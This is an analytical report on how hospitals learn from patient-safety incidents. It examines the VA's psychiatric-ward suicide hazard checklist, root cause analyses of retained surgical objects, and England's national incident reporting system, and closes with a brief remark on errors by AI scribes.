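There was also no control group, because the VA ordered all its hospitals to start using the checklist at the same time. If it had introduced the checklist in stages, researchers could have compared wards already using it with those still waiting. But with about three deaths a year, even that comparison might have been inconclusive. Including suicide attempts would have given researchers more cases to compare. The centre's staff found 243 reports of suicides and attempts on these wards between December 1999 and December 2011, but that count also depends on how readily hospital staff report attempts.

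Patients were also spending less time on the wards, which left less time for a suicide to happen there. Dividing one rate in the table by the other gives an average stay of about 20 days in 2001 and 11 days in 2012. Shorter stays can explain only a small part of the fall, because suicides per million days of care dropped by three-quarters, from 2.72 to 0.69. Watts and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't exclude two other explanations. The wards may have begun admitting patients who were less at risk, and some patients may have died after discharge instead of on the ward.

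Other parts of VA care were changing at the same time. *Changes in Suicide Rates and in Mental Health Staffing* examines how changes in staffing and suicide rates were related across VA regions from 2005 to 2009. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*, an overview of VA policy, links larger increases in outpatient staff to falling suicide rates among patients in the same regions. Better outpatient care could affect who is admitted to a ward and in what condition.

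The count of deaths might be incomplete too, because Watts and colleagues found the deaths by searching RCA reports. GAO's *VA Health Care* (2015), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that VA hospitals completed 18% fewer RCAs in 2014 than in 2010, even though reports of adverse events rose by 7%. A VA team later blamed the drop on high turnover among patient safety managers and a deteriorating safety culture. Probably few deaths are missing, though, because the VA requires an RCA for every inpatient suicide and a death on a locked ward is hard to overlook.

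Despite these problems, several facts favour a real effect. Suicide among VA patients in general fell much more slowly. The *2023 National Veteran Suicide Prevention Annual Report* (2023) shows that the rate among patients with mental health or substance use diagnoses fell by about a quarter in twenty years, from 77.8 per 100,000 in 2001 to 58.2 in 2021. These patients are not a proper control group for people on a locked ward, but whatever helped them is unlikely to explain a drop of around 80% on the wards.

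The timing of the later deaths is also consistent with the checklist preventing suicides. Three of the five occurred in 2008, when hospitals were still working through their first lists of hazards, and only two in the next seven years. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the VA made the checklist compulsory in the year with the lowest suicide rate up to then, rather than after a spike.

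Finally, removing hazards probably works better than watching patients more closely. Watts and colleagues cite a 2003 estimate by the American Psychiatric Association that a third of inpatient suicides in the US happened while staff were checking the patient every 15 minutes. *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings*, a review by researchers outside the VA programme, reports that the ward's premises played a part in 84% of suicides.

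The checklist therefore probably prevented some deaths, but 82% is likely to overstate its effect because it includes the decline that came before the checklist. Measured from the 2007 rate, the fall is 69%. All four members of Watts's team also worked for the centre that runs the programme, so an independent analysis would be useful.

Even if removing the hazards saved lives, hospitals might have found those hazards without any RCAs. Other programmes have relied on clinicians' experience or on engineers' methods for spotting potential hazards, and in one study patients pointed out weaknesses that staff had not thought of. But the VA's reports had the advantage of showing which hazards had already been involved in deaths and attempts across the country. Mills told U.S. Medicine that he still adds items when problems come up that his team has never heard of.

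### Physical changes and staff routines

Watts and colleagues think the improvement lasted because the checklist mostly led to physical changes to buildings. Most programmes in mental health train staff to do something new, and their effects tend to fade as people leave or stop doing it. In an interview with VA Research Currents (2016), Watts described the checklist as "hardwiring" changes into the ward so that staff don't have to remember them. He also said the effect could be lost if, years later, someone who doesn't know why a fitting was removed puts it back for convenience. The study did not compare the checklist with a training programme, so his explanation is plausible but untested.

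Later figures suggest that suicides on the wards stayed rare for at least two more years. The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, states in *Patient Suicide on a Locked Mental Health Unit* (2019) that VA facilities reported 37 inpatient suicides from 2012 to 2017, only two of them on locked psychiatric wards. Watts and colleagues had already counted one in 2012, so at most one more occurred in 2016 and 2017, provided both sources define the wards the same way.

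The other 35 deaths fell outside the checklist's original scope. In *Retrospective analysis of reported suicide deaths and attempts*, Mills, Soncrant and Gunnar (2021) pooled 847 RCA reports from all parts of VA hospitals up to December 2018, covering 89 deaths and 758 attempts. They recommended removing similar hazards from general medical wards where possible. They gave no rates, so we can't tell from their totals whether deaths on other wards were rising or falling.

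In early 2019 a patient died by suicide on a locked ward in West Palm Beach, Florida. The checklist had been compulsory for more than eleven years, but the ward's inspectors had not recognised the hazard that played a part in the death. Only 44% of the staff who were supposed to be trained in the checklist had been. The ward's cameras had not worked for at least three years, and a patient could go unseen for more than 25 minutes even though staff made rounds every 15. Physical fixes may need little attention once they are in place, but someone has to recognise the hazard first.

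The OIG told the hospital to write a policy for the 15-minute checks, train staff in it and find a way to confirm they followed it. The hospital did so, and the OIG closed those recommendations in April 2020. In 2021 an internal investigation found that four staff members had skipped checks and falsified the records. It recommended reviewing video at random and considering electronic monitoring, but the hospital put neither into practice.

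In March 2024 a patient on the same ward killed his or her roommate. VA OIG's *Review of Inpatient Mental Health Unit Processes* (2026) found many of the 2019 problems again. Staff were checking patients from the doorway when they needed to go into the room, and one nursing assistant admitted recording a check without seeing the patient. The hospital had kept up its audits since 2019, but they covered only the paperwork. By then the checklist also contained rules about which patients could share a room. Following one of those rules would have kept these two patients in separate rooms, but the ward's chief nurse for mental health did not know about it.

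Inspectors went to this ward because people had died there, so it may be much worse than the average VA ward. But the case shows that a hospital can complete every recommended action and still have the same problem five years later. Checking the records showed whether staff had filled in a form, not whether they had made sure each patient was safe, which was the purpose of the rounds.

### Other VA studies and the risk of selective publication

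VA researchers have reported other successes besides the ward checklist. In *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety*, Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti (2022) found ten studies of whether actions recommended by VA RCAs had prevented similar events. All ten reported an improvement, but all were retrospective and they measured success in different ways. Shah and colleagues want future studies to focus on measurable patient outcomes.

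A perfect record can suggest that failures are missing. Suppose that half of all such actions work. If researchers picked ten at random and published every result, the chance of ten successes would be about one in a thousand. But if they mostly write up the actions that seem to have worked, ten successes out of ten would be expected. In a retrospective study, researchers may also see the figures before they choose which outcome to measure and which years to compare.

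Ten studies are also very few compared with the number of analyses, since the VA's database held 847 reports on suicides and attempts alone. A fairer test would be to choose a set of RCAs before anyone knows the results and follow up every action that came out of them. That would include analyses that changed little, like those of objects left inside surgical patients.

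## Objects left inside surgical patients: a case where analysis was repeated and so were the events

Surgical teams occasionally leave a sponge, a needle or part of an instrument inside a patient. The usual safeguard is the surgical count, in which nurses count these items before the operation and again as the surgeon closes the wound. *Retained surgical sponges* (2014) cites an estimate of up to one retained item in 5,500 operations. Many health authorities require hospitals to analyse each case, so retained objects are a good test of whether root cause analysis (RCA) stops a failure from recurring. The results are much less encouraging than those from the VA's psychiatric wards.

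*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined all 302 root cause analyses that a large US teaching hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008. Of these, 25 were about objects left inside surgical patients, or about three a year, and these events continued throughout the eight years. Medication errors and operations on the wrong part of the body also recurred.

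New York State required a root cause analysis after every serious event. At this hospital, a team of six to eight people typically interviewed those involved, met once or twice and agreed on a report. The team then chose one of four verdicts, which ranged from "standard of care met, no action needed" to a finding that an individual had fallen short. In 196 of the 302 cases, the team decided that no action was needed and proposed none. In doing so, it confused explaining the event with assigning blame. Staff can meet every professional standard and still leave a sponge in a patient, so the same event can happen again if nothing changes.

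The other 106 analyses led to several hundred proposals. Kellogg and colleagues give the total as 731 in their abstract and 499 in their text, but the percentages are the same in both and match the smaller total. Training made up 20% of the proposals, process changes 19.6%, and reinforcing existing policy 15.2%. Changes to the physical environment made up only 4.8%, and changes to computer systems 4.6%.

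After staff left a sponge inside a patient during one operation, the team wrote, "Analysis confirmed that our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence." It attributed the failure to human error and proposed re-emphasising the policy at two staff meetings.

There was good reason to doubt the policy. *Using Adjunct Technology with the Surgical Count* (Angelilli, 2025) cites a review of 319 cases of retained sponges. Staff counted the sponges in 77.4% of these cases, and 80.6% of the time they reported the count as correct. *A Socio-Technical Exploration for Reducing & Mitigating the Risk of Retained Foreign Objects* cites a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 99% for manual counting. At those rates, counting catches about three-quarters of the items that staff would otherwise leave behind, and raises a false alarm in about one in a hundred of the other operations.

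Even that small rate of false alarms matters because retained objects are rare. Suppose that without a count, staff would leave an object behind in one of every 1,000 operations. In 100,000 operations, counting would catch 77 of the 100 objects left behind but would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 13 of every 14 alarms would be false, which would make a true alarm easy to dismiss.

These figures don't show whether staff count carelessly or whether even careful counting often fails in a busy operating theatre. Reminding staff of the policy might help in the first case, at least for a while, but would do nothing in the second. Watching some counts would have helped the hospital tell which it was.

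### What the repeated events prove

Kellogg and colleagues think the events kept recurring because of the kinds of solutions the teams proposed. This is plausible, but their data don't establish it. They studied only one hospital, with no comparison group, and they don't report how many of the 25 analyses of retained objects led to proposals or whether the hospital carried those proposals out.

The analyses may still have helped, even though the events recurred. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases in eight years is roughly one in 11,000 operations. That is about half the upper estimate of one in 5,500. The hospital was therefore probably not unusually dangerous, and earlier improvements may already have lowered its rate.

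An improvement during the eight years would also have been hard to detect. If the risk had halved midway, one would expect about 17 of the 25 cases in the first four years and eight in the last four. But if the risk had not changed, there would still be about a 5% chance of eight or fewer cases falling in the last four years. Kellogg and colleagues report no test for such a change. Although the repeated events are good evidence that the analyses did not remove the hazard, they provide little evidence about whether the analyses reduced it.

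### Weak recommendations in other hospitals

Other hospitals also rely on weak actions. The Hong Kong review by Kwok and colleagues included 29 cases of retained objects among its 214 reports. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded the recommendations from 227 RCAs in Victoria, Australia. In 165 of those RCAs (72%), the investigators made no strong recommendation. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled recommendations from ten studies, including the three from New York, Hong Kong and Victoria.

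| Review | Recommendations graded | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, Hong Kong, 2016–2018 | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Hibbert and colleagues, Victoria, 2010–2015 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Lea and colleagues, ten studies | 3,262 | 7% | 28% | 65% |

Victoria looks much better than Hong Kong, but a medium grade can overstate how strong a recommendation is. Kwok and colleagues count revising an existing policy as medium, and this was one of the two most common kinds of recommendation in Victoria. Lea and colleagues also found 1,317 recommendations that did not fit the usual hierarchy, about half of them because they were too vague. For example, one hospital recommended "provide counseling" 280 times.

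These grades remain predictions, and Lea and colleagues note that very little evidence from healthcare supports the action hierarchies hospitals use. None of the studies they reviewed fully reported whether incidents recurred, and only Kellogg and colleagues reported that similar incidents had happened again. In another of the studies, managers rated 84% of the actions they had carried out as having made things "better" or "much better". That is more encouraging, but managers may be inclined to think well of changes they made themselves.

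*How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety* (Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies and found only two that could show, to some extent, that RCAs had made patients safer. It concluded that RCA is useful for finding causes but not for putting in place measures that prevent recurrence. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because some of the studies relied on staff interviews, which can't show whether incidents became rarer. The review shows that good evidence of benefit is scarce, but concluding that there is no benefit would require studies that properly tested for it.

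### Repeated cases under a regulator's supervision

These events may recur because hospitals don't carry out their own recommendations. California offers a partial test, because its health department investigates serious surgical errors, fines the hospital and confirms that it has followed an improvement plan. Fines start at $75,000 and can reach $125,000 for a third violation. *Rates of Serious Surgical Errors in California and Plans to Prevent Recurrence* (Cohen, Lui and colleagues, 2021) examines 142 errors that led to penalties from 2007 to 2017, 94 of which involved objects left inside patients.

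Sixteen hospitals received more than one penalty for a retained object. At twelve of them, the repeats occurred in different departments. The improvement plans did not make clear whether the whole hospital had to adopt the changes or only the department where the error had happened. A department could therefore carry out its plan fully while the same hazard remained in other departments.

The plans also resembled the ones hospitals choose for themselves. Of the 89 legible plans for retained objects, 75 included checking whether staff followed policy and 55 included revising a policy. Only 24 included new equipment, such as electronically detectable sponges or racks that make used sponges easier to count.

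Some of the sixteen hospitals may have been unlucky. If the 94 cases had fallen at random on California's 559 hospitals, about seven hospitals would have had more than one. Chance would produce still more repeats at large hospitals, because they perform more operations. The penalties probably cover only a fraction of actual cases. Cohen and colleagues calculate a rate of one serious surgical error of any kind per 200,000 operations, far below the usual estimates for retained objects alone.

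### England's count of never events

England publishes a national count of "never events", which are serious incidents that hospitals should be able to prevent altogether. Provisional figures from NHS England (2026) show 403 never events between April 2025 and March 2026. Wrong-site surgery, which includes injections and nerve blocks on the wrong side, accounted for 166, and retained objects for 121. Another 50 patients received the wrong implant. Nine of those implants were lenses, and the hospital in the cataract example made the same kind of error twice.

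These failures clearly still happen, but the count can't show whether they are becoming rarer, because NHS England doesn't give the number of operations alongside it. Even if the underlying risk stayed the same, the yearly number of retained objects could easily vary by chance between about 100 and 143.

The definition of a never event also affects the count. NHS England uses a list published in 2018, so a difference from earlier years could reflect a change in the list rather than a change in safety. Hospitals often report incidents before they have finished investigating them, and 13 of the 416 they first reported for 2025–26 did not appear to meet the definition. NHS England consulted on whether the never-events framework still helps to improve safety, and announced in September 2025 that it would explore a new approach. It had already changed how hospitals investigate incidents.

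### Wrong explanations and weak actions

A root cause analysis can fail because its explanation is wrong or because the hospital does little about a correct one. Better investigators could correct a wrong explanation, but they would not help a hospital that knows the cause and can't afford to remove it.

Investigators often stop at human error. In the Hong Kong reports, 46% of the stated causes concerned staff behaviour, and the most common single cause was a policy violation. Safety researchers use "violation" to mean deliberately breaking a rule. But Kwok and colleagues noticed that many of these reports described staff who had forgotten a step or been unaware of the situation, with no evidence that they meant to break a rule and no inquiry into why it had happened.

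To be useful, an explanation has to identify a condition that the hospital can change, such as an interruption during the count or two sponges that stick together. The explanation that the nurse miscounted can pass a simple counterfactual test, since the surgeon would have removed the sponge if the count had been correct. But a hospital can't simply decide that nurses will stop miscounting.

Peerally and colleagues describe several pressures that lead investigators to stop too soon. One is hindsight. An investigator who knows that a sponge stayed inside the patient can easily see which moment mattered, but the nurse counting dozens of items had no such warning. Another is the term "root cause", which suggests that there is only one. Popular techniques such as the "five whys", in which investigators keep asking why until they reach an underlying cause, tend to produce a single chain of events.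 PSNet reports that some people prefer the term "systems analysis" for this reason.

A single chain of causes explains retained objects especially badly. According to a PSNet primer, they usually result from several mistakes by several people. In its example, a sponge was left inside a heart patient even though the nurses had called the count correct.

Investigators are usually local staff with little training, and they have to finish within about 45 days in the US or 60 in the UK. In Hong Kong, the hospital authority had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009, at least seven years before the incidents that Kwok and colleagues reviewed. Peerally and colleagues add that a team may settle on a cause that suits everyone and leave out causes that the hospital feels unable to fix. In that case the lack of a good remedy has distorted the explanation, so failures to explain and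 failures to fix are not always separate.

In other cases the investigators explained the failure well but recommended too little. At the New York hospital, one count was wrong, so the staff ordered an X-ray. The image did not cover the patient's whole abdomen, and nobody saw the sponge. The cause was specific and easy to fix, for example by requiring an image of the whole abdomen whenever a count is wrong. The investigators recommended only that the surgeon and the radiologist "should collaborate" on what to image. The hospital in the cataract example responded just as weakly to a sound explanation.

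The Hong Kong figures suggest that this is common. Excluding lack of training, about a third of the stated causes were system faults, such as poor communication or equipment. But fewer than a fifth of the recommendations were strong or medium, so investigators seem to have found more of these faults than they tried to remove.

Hospitals have understandable reasons for choosing weak actions. A staff meeting is cheap and quick, while redesigning equipment may be beyond a hospital's power. A device manufacturer may have contributed to an accident, but an RCA team can't order it to change its product, so the team assigns the work to the hospital's own staff. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. Hospitals also have little incentive to check whether an action worked. Peerally and colleagues warn that the analysis can become a "tombstone", a memorial that lets the organisation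 say it has done something.

It isn't clear which kind of failure is more common, because researchers who grade recommendations usually work from the written reports and don't reinvestigate the incidents. A recommendation to retrain staff could come from a poor explanation or from a good one that the hospital found too expensive to act on.

### A stronger action against retained sponges

Some hospitals have made the count less dependent on people. PSNet's *Undetected Foreign Object* describes a system in which every sponge carries its own code. Staff scan each sponge before using it and again after removing it, and the scanner tracks any that are missing. At the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, staff had been leaving a cotton sponge in a patient about once every 76 days. After the clinic introduced coded sponges, it had no such cases for 18 months. The old rate would have led to about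 seven cases in that time, and the probability of having none by chance would be less than one in a thousand.

*Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments* describes a randomised trial in which 298 patients had operations with either traditional or barcode-assisted sponge counting. The barcode system detected significantly more miscounted and misplaced sponges. The trial was too small to show whether it also reduced retained sponges, because at a rate of one case in 5,500 operations there would probably have been none in either group.

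The Mayo result is the best sign that hospitals which only reminded staff to count could have done more. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison in one organisation, and it covers only cotton sponges. In England's figures, 53 of the 121 retained objects were surgical or vaginal swabs, so coded swabs could have prevented at most 44% of the cases. The other objects included 26 guide wires and 22 surgical instruments.

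### Attempts to improve the recommendations

The best-known reform is the National Patient Safety Foundation's 2015 guide, which renamed root cause analysis (RCA) "root cause analysis and actions", or RCA2. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made RCA compulsory for the most serious events in 1997, and at many hospitals it became a "check-the-box" exercise. RCA2 was meant to correct this, according to *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025). It rejects human error as a root cause, ranks actions by strength, and calls for hospitals to choose, based on risk, which events to investigate.

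RCA2 also allows hospitals to analyse similar incidents together, as the VA did with suicides. *A qualitative content analysis of retained surgical items* (2020) shows how this could help with retained objects. It found cases in which staff left a drain in a patient after surgery, when surgical counts no longer apply, so better counting in the operating theatre would not have prevented them.

Behrhorst and colleagues give no figures on whether incidents recur less often at hospitals that use RCA2. Their example of a strong action also shows that the grading is uncertain. They suggest adding a flag to electronic health records to alert clinicians to similar test results. Kwok and colleagues would probably rate this action medium, because that is how they rate software changes, or even weak if they treated the flag as a warning.

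The Dutch researchers Bos, van der Laan and colleagues (2024) tried to make grading more systematic in *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis*. They first ask whether a recommendation is clear, describes the intended change, and explains how that change would reduce the risk or the harm. They then grade the recommendations that pass by whether they act before or after the event, and whether they eliminate the hazard or only control it. If a patient died from an overdose of a medicine, for example, removing that medicine from the hospital would get the highest grade, while having a nurse check patients and give an antidote when needed would get the lowest.

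Of 442 recommendations in Dutch reports on surgical incidents, only 161 passed the initial questions, and 70 of those (16% of all 442) received the highest grade. When seven experts separately graded the same 16 recommendations, their agreement was only fair (0.38, where 1 is perfect), so a hospital's grade could depend on which expert it asked.

*Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis* (de Feiter, Visser and colleagues, 2025) is a before-and-after study of whether training people in this method improves their recommendations. At a patient safety conference in 2023, 36 health professionals worked in groups on a real case in which a patient had not properly resumed treatment with a blood thinner. They wrote recommendations, attended a three-hour workshop and then revised their recommendations. Among the five groups that finished, the share of recommendations that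 passed the initial questions rose from 61% to 83%.

The improvement came entirely from deleting recommendations. The groups began with 36, of which 22 passed. They deleted 13, including three that had passed, and added none, which left 23, of which 19 passed. Removing the ten poor ones was still useful, because a hospital has limited time to spend on recommendations. But only four of the remaining recommendations moved into a stronger category, and in a test after the training, participants on average answered only one question in eight fully correctly.

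The statistical evidence is also weaker than the researchers' reported *p*-value of 0.005 suggests. An ordinary chi-square test on their counts gives about 0.08, so the difference could more easily be chance. No one carried out the recommendations, so the study can't show whether the training would protect patients. De Feiter and colleagues suggest a larger trial comparing training with usual practice, possibly with the training introduced in stages, and say it is essential to find out whether better-graded recommendations lead to less harm.

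## England's national reporting system: collecting incidents without explaining them

A hospital that leaves objects inside three patients a year has few cases to learn from. England tried to solve this problem by pooling reports from the whole country. In 2003 the National Patient Safety Agency, a public body, set up the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), a database of incidents that had harmed or could have harmed National Health Service (NHS) patients. Louch, Macrae and colleagues explain in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (2025) that the agency planned to look for patterns in the reports and send out safety alerts, so that an accident at one hospital would be less likely to recur at another.

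By the end of March 2005, staff in England and Wales had reported 85,342 incidents, according to Digital Health's *National patient safety database delivers first results* (2005). In the year to March 2022, English organisations alone reported 2,345,817, or about 6,400 a day, according to NHS England's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2022). The database collected many reports, but it is much harder to tell whether it made care safer.

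### What happened to a typical report

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a medicine three hours late, without causing harm. She reports this on her hospital's own software, and the hospital later uploads the report to the NRLS in a batch with others. From 2021 to early 2024, the median delay between an incident and its report reaching the national database ranged from 18 to 32 days, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*.

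Her report would have been typical, because 70.6% of the incidents in 2021–22 caused no harm and another 26.0% caused little. The clinicians on the national team would probably never have read it. According to NHS England's *NRLS official statistics publications* (2021), they individually reviewed every report of severe harm or death, but those made up about 0.6% of the total. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance* says the team reviewed around 32,000 records a year in total, including patients' reports and coroners' letters. Even if all of those had come from the NRLS, the team would have read only about one report in 73.

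Analysts used the rest to look for trends. Their first results, in 2005, led the agency to prioritize blood-thinning drugs, problems identifying patients, and emergency trolleys without the right equipment. Pooling the reports had some value, because a single hospital might not have noticed these patterns. But knowing that trolleys often lack equipment doesn't explain why nobody restocked a particular one.

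Hospitals did investigate the incidents they classed as serious, and recorded them in a separate national system. For most other reported incidents, they only filled in a form.

NHS England closed the NRLS in June 2024, when it held about 30 million reports, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. Its replacement, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE), had been running since July 2021. Reports now arrive as soon as staff file them, and the service also collects examples of good care. Between January and March 2026 it received 829,300 records, 97% of them incidents, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England patient safety event data quarterly publication*. The new service collects reports faster, but that doesn't by itself explain any more incidents.

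### Why a rising count can mean more harm or more honesty

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents in a year and staff report 20% of them, which makes 200 reports. The next year it has only 600 incidents, but staff trust their managers more and report half of them, which makes 300 reports. Reports have risen by 50% while incidents have fallen by 40%. The hospital would also have had 300 reports if incidents had risen to 1,500 and staff had still reported 20% of them.

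NHS England therefore warns readers not to treat a rise or fall in reports as a change in safety. The advice is sensible, but it means nobody could use a change in the total to detect danger or prove that the system was working.

The figures changed when hospitals moved to the new service, which shows how much they depend on how incidents are recorded. The table compares the average month under the old system (January 2021 to September 2023) with the average month after all hospital trusts had switched (July to December 2024).

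| Physical harm | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

Recorded deaths more than doubled. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely and suggests other explanations. Hospitals used to check the degree of harm before uploading a report, whereas the new service receives reports immediately. Staff may also be grading incidents less accurately because the service is unfamiliar, or giving less priority to incidents that did little harm. These explanations are plausible, but so much changed at once that a real increase of, say, 20% could go undetected.

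Publication deadlines also affected the count. Hospitals sent the NRLS 276,300 reports in May 2022 but 183,903 in June, mainly because many uploaded large batches in May in time for a statistical publication.

### What studies of reporting systems found

The best-known review of the evidence is *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015). It covers 43 studies published between January 1999 and March 2014, including 16 from the US and 14 from the UK. Each study either compared incident reporting with another way of finding incidents or described what had changed because of the reports.

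The reviewers chose studies for their relevance and did not grade them with a standard quality checklist, because many described improvement projects without a conventional research design. Weak studies could therefore count as much as strong ones. Selective publication may also have made reporting systems look more effective than they are, as it may have done for the VA's analyses.

Eight of the studies compared reporting with other methods and gave no strong evidence that reporting was better. In one English hospital, patients' medical records showed unplanned transfers to intensive care and unplanned returns to the operating theatre, none of which staff had reported as incidents. Medical records have gaps too. In an Australian intensive care unit, staff reported near misses and equipment problems that were missing from the records, which did include infections and untreated pain that staff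 had not reported.

The other 35 studies looked at what reporting led to, and 33 described changes to procedures or equipment, such as new prescription forms, double checks and bar codes. Few measured whether patients were safer afterwards. Twelve studies described training, but only one linked it to fewer errors. All four examples of new technology reportedly worked. In one, radiotherapy staff at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital, hid the treatment settings that a patient didn't currently need, and nobody reported a treatment out of sequence after that. This fits the action hierarchy, though there were only four examples.

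Some of the apparent successes also rely on the reporting system to measure its own effect. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales used its reports to find the times of day when violence and self-harm were most common, then changed its staffing and introduced group therapy. Reported incidents fell significantly over two years. That may well reflect a real improvement, but staff may instead have reported fewer of the incidents that occurred.

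Reporting worked best where people agreed on what to report and someone had the power to act. Doctors' reports of suspected drug reactions are the clearest example. Between 1969 and 2002, US regulators added many warnings to drug labels, and 75 products left the market because of safety concerns. A rare reaction may occur only once in any one hospital, so pooling reports is a good way to find it. A regulator can then restrict the drug everywhere, but there is no equivalent remedy for falls on a ward.

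Stavropoulou and colleagues also looked for what management theorists call double-loop learning, in which an organisation changes its goals or assumptions as well as correcting the error. Ten studies claimed changes of this kind, such as a better safety culture, but none gave enough evidence to support the claim. The review also cites an estimate that filling in report forms took up the equivalent of up to 1,184 NHS employees' entire working time. It concludes that there is little evidence that reporting ultimately improves patient outcomes, but notes that this may be partly because outcomes are hard to measure.

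*Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals*, a later review by Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, suggests that researchers still pay more attention to incident reports than to how hospitals respond to them. It covers 41 studies, with 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals. Only 15 of the studies described any action to prevent further incidents. Those 15 gave 118 detailed examples, of which 27% were strong, 42% intermediate and 31% weak. The share of strong actions is much higher than in the reviews of root cause analyses from Hong Kong and Australia, but researchers may have published their best examples. The review also cites a Finnish study in which only 2.7% of 16,019 reports led to a written recommendation.

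In the studies that gave the reporters' professions, nurses filed 84% of the reports and doctors filed 5%. A database built from such reports probably contains far more about giving medicines than about choosing them.

### What health care did not copy from aviation

Hospitals adopted incident reporting because it seemed to have made flying safer. In 2016 the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* that they had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach. Early advocates of patient safety liked the example of a faulty orange wire. If an engineer finds one in a single aircraft, airlines check every aircraft of that type. Macrae contrasted this with British Airways in 1989, which had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations and too few staff to search them for trends. In his view, health care similarly built up more reports than it could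 analyze.

Aviation had been investigating serious accidents for decades before it developed incident reporting. Airlines use a report to start an inquiry and don't expect the report itself to explain the incident. Reports typically go to a safety team that is independent of the reporter's own managers and answers to the board. The team investigates with the people who do the work, and managers then have to account for what they have improved. An independent national body investigates the most serious events. England now has one for health care too, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body.

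Macrae sums up the problem as "we collect too much and do too little." He points out that falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports the NRLS was receiving, and that one more report of an ordinary fall adds little. If staff keep reporting the same kind of event, their organisation is learning poorly from good reporting. He also thinks hospitals waste effort making reports more detailed, since early accounts are often wrong and a proper investigation will establish the details anyway.

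His argument explains the pattern in the Stavropoulou review well, but he bases it on a comparison between industries, and no one has shown that the NHS would have had fewer incidents if it had spent the same money on investigators. Aircraft of one type also share their wiring, whereas two hospitals may differ in layout, staffing and equipment, so a remedy that works in one may not suit the other. Copies of an AI model are more like aircraft. If a fault lies in the model itself, every hospital using that version has it, and the supplier can correct it for all of them at once.

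### Choosing which incidents to investigate

The NHS first tried to narrow its efforts with the Serious Incident Framework, which it updated in 2015. The framework set thresholds for the incidents that needed the most intensive investigation and recommended root cause analysis. Louch and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, published from 2015 onwards, of how English organisations had handled incidents before the next reform. Macrae co-wrote the review, so it isn't fully independent support for his argument.

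Root cause analysis was the usual method of investigation. Of the 29 mental health trusts that answered one questionnaire, 27 named it as their main method. Investigators in the same study had less training than the recommended standard. In a study of 133 radiation incidents during CT scans, staff closed investigations after an average of 18 days and typically recommended support and further training.

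Staff often didn't find out what their reports had achieved. In one survey of people who had filed a report, 28% had received feedback on the action taken, 33% thought the main problem had been solved, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again. The 60% is a share of respondents, not of incidents, so it isn't a recurrence rate. Still, people who see the same problem return and hear nothing about their report have little reason to file another.

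In August 2022 NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework to replace the 2015 rules. The new framework doesn't distinguish "Serious Incidents" from other patient safety incidents, so an incident no longer gets a full investigation just because it has that label. Organisations are meant to respond in proportion to what they can learn, which should lead to fewer but deeper investigations. *Incident reporting and patient safety* had already suggested in 2007 that analysing a few incidents thoroughly is probably more valuable than glancing at many.

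Suppose a hospital has 200 falls a year and already knows the main causes. Then a new infusion pump delivers ten times the intended dose, but a nurse stops it in time. If the hospital chose what to investigate based on harm, it would investigate a fall that broke a patient's hip and might ignore the pump. It would investigate the pump if it chose based on what it could learn, because nobody yet knows what went wrong and other wards use the same model.

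A hospital that chooses in this way might decide that it has nothing to learn from an incident that would embarrass it, or might miss a rare cause among common events. If one fall in 100 is due to a faulty bed brake, a hospital that investigates 20 falls at random has only an 18% chance of including such a case. But once an investigator has found one faulty brake, a national database becomes much more useful, because analysts can search it for others.

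Even people who run investigations disagree about when to skip one. Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, surveyed about 100 people involved in incident reviews, mostly in Australia. Some 95% thought investigations were a valuable use of resources, but only 53% agreed that organisations should be free not to investigate when they were unlikely to learn anything new. While 68% agreed that the actions taken after investigations prevent similar incidents, only 53% agreed that learning from previous incidents prevents repeats. These are nearly the same question, so their confidence seems to depend on the wording. In interviews, participants described a learned powerlessness that led teams to recommend weaker and cheaper actions, and a new rule for selecting incidents wouldn't change that.

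The review by Louch and colleagues is part of the Response Study, which is evaluating the English reform while hospitals introduce it. Researchers can't evaluate the reform from the national counts, because hospitals were changing their recording system during the same period. NHS England also lists the reform as one possible reason staff might be recording fewer incidents with little or no harm. A better evaluation would follow particular hazards that hospitals had investigated and use medical records to compare how often those hazards harmed patients before and after.

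### When one case at a time is too slow

A deeper investigation usually takes longer. With AI, learning from one patient at one hospital could be far too slow, because one faulty update can reach every hospital on the same day. The NHS is rapidly introducing AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical record. Their mistakes can be hard to spot because the text reads well even when it is wrong, so staff may not report them.

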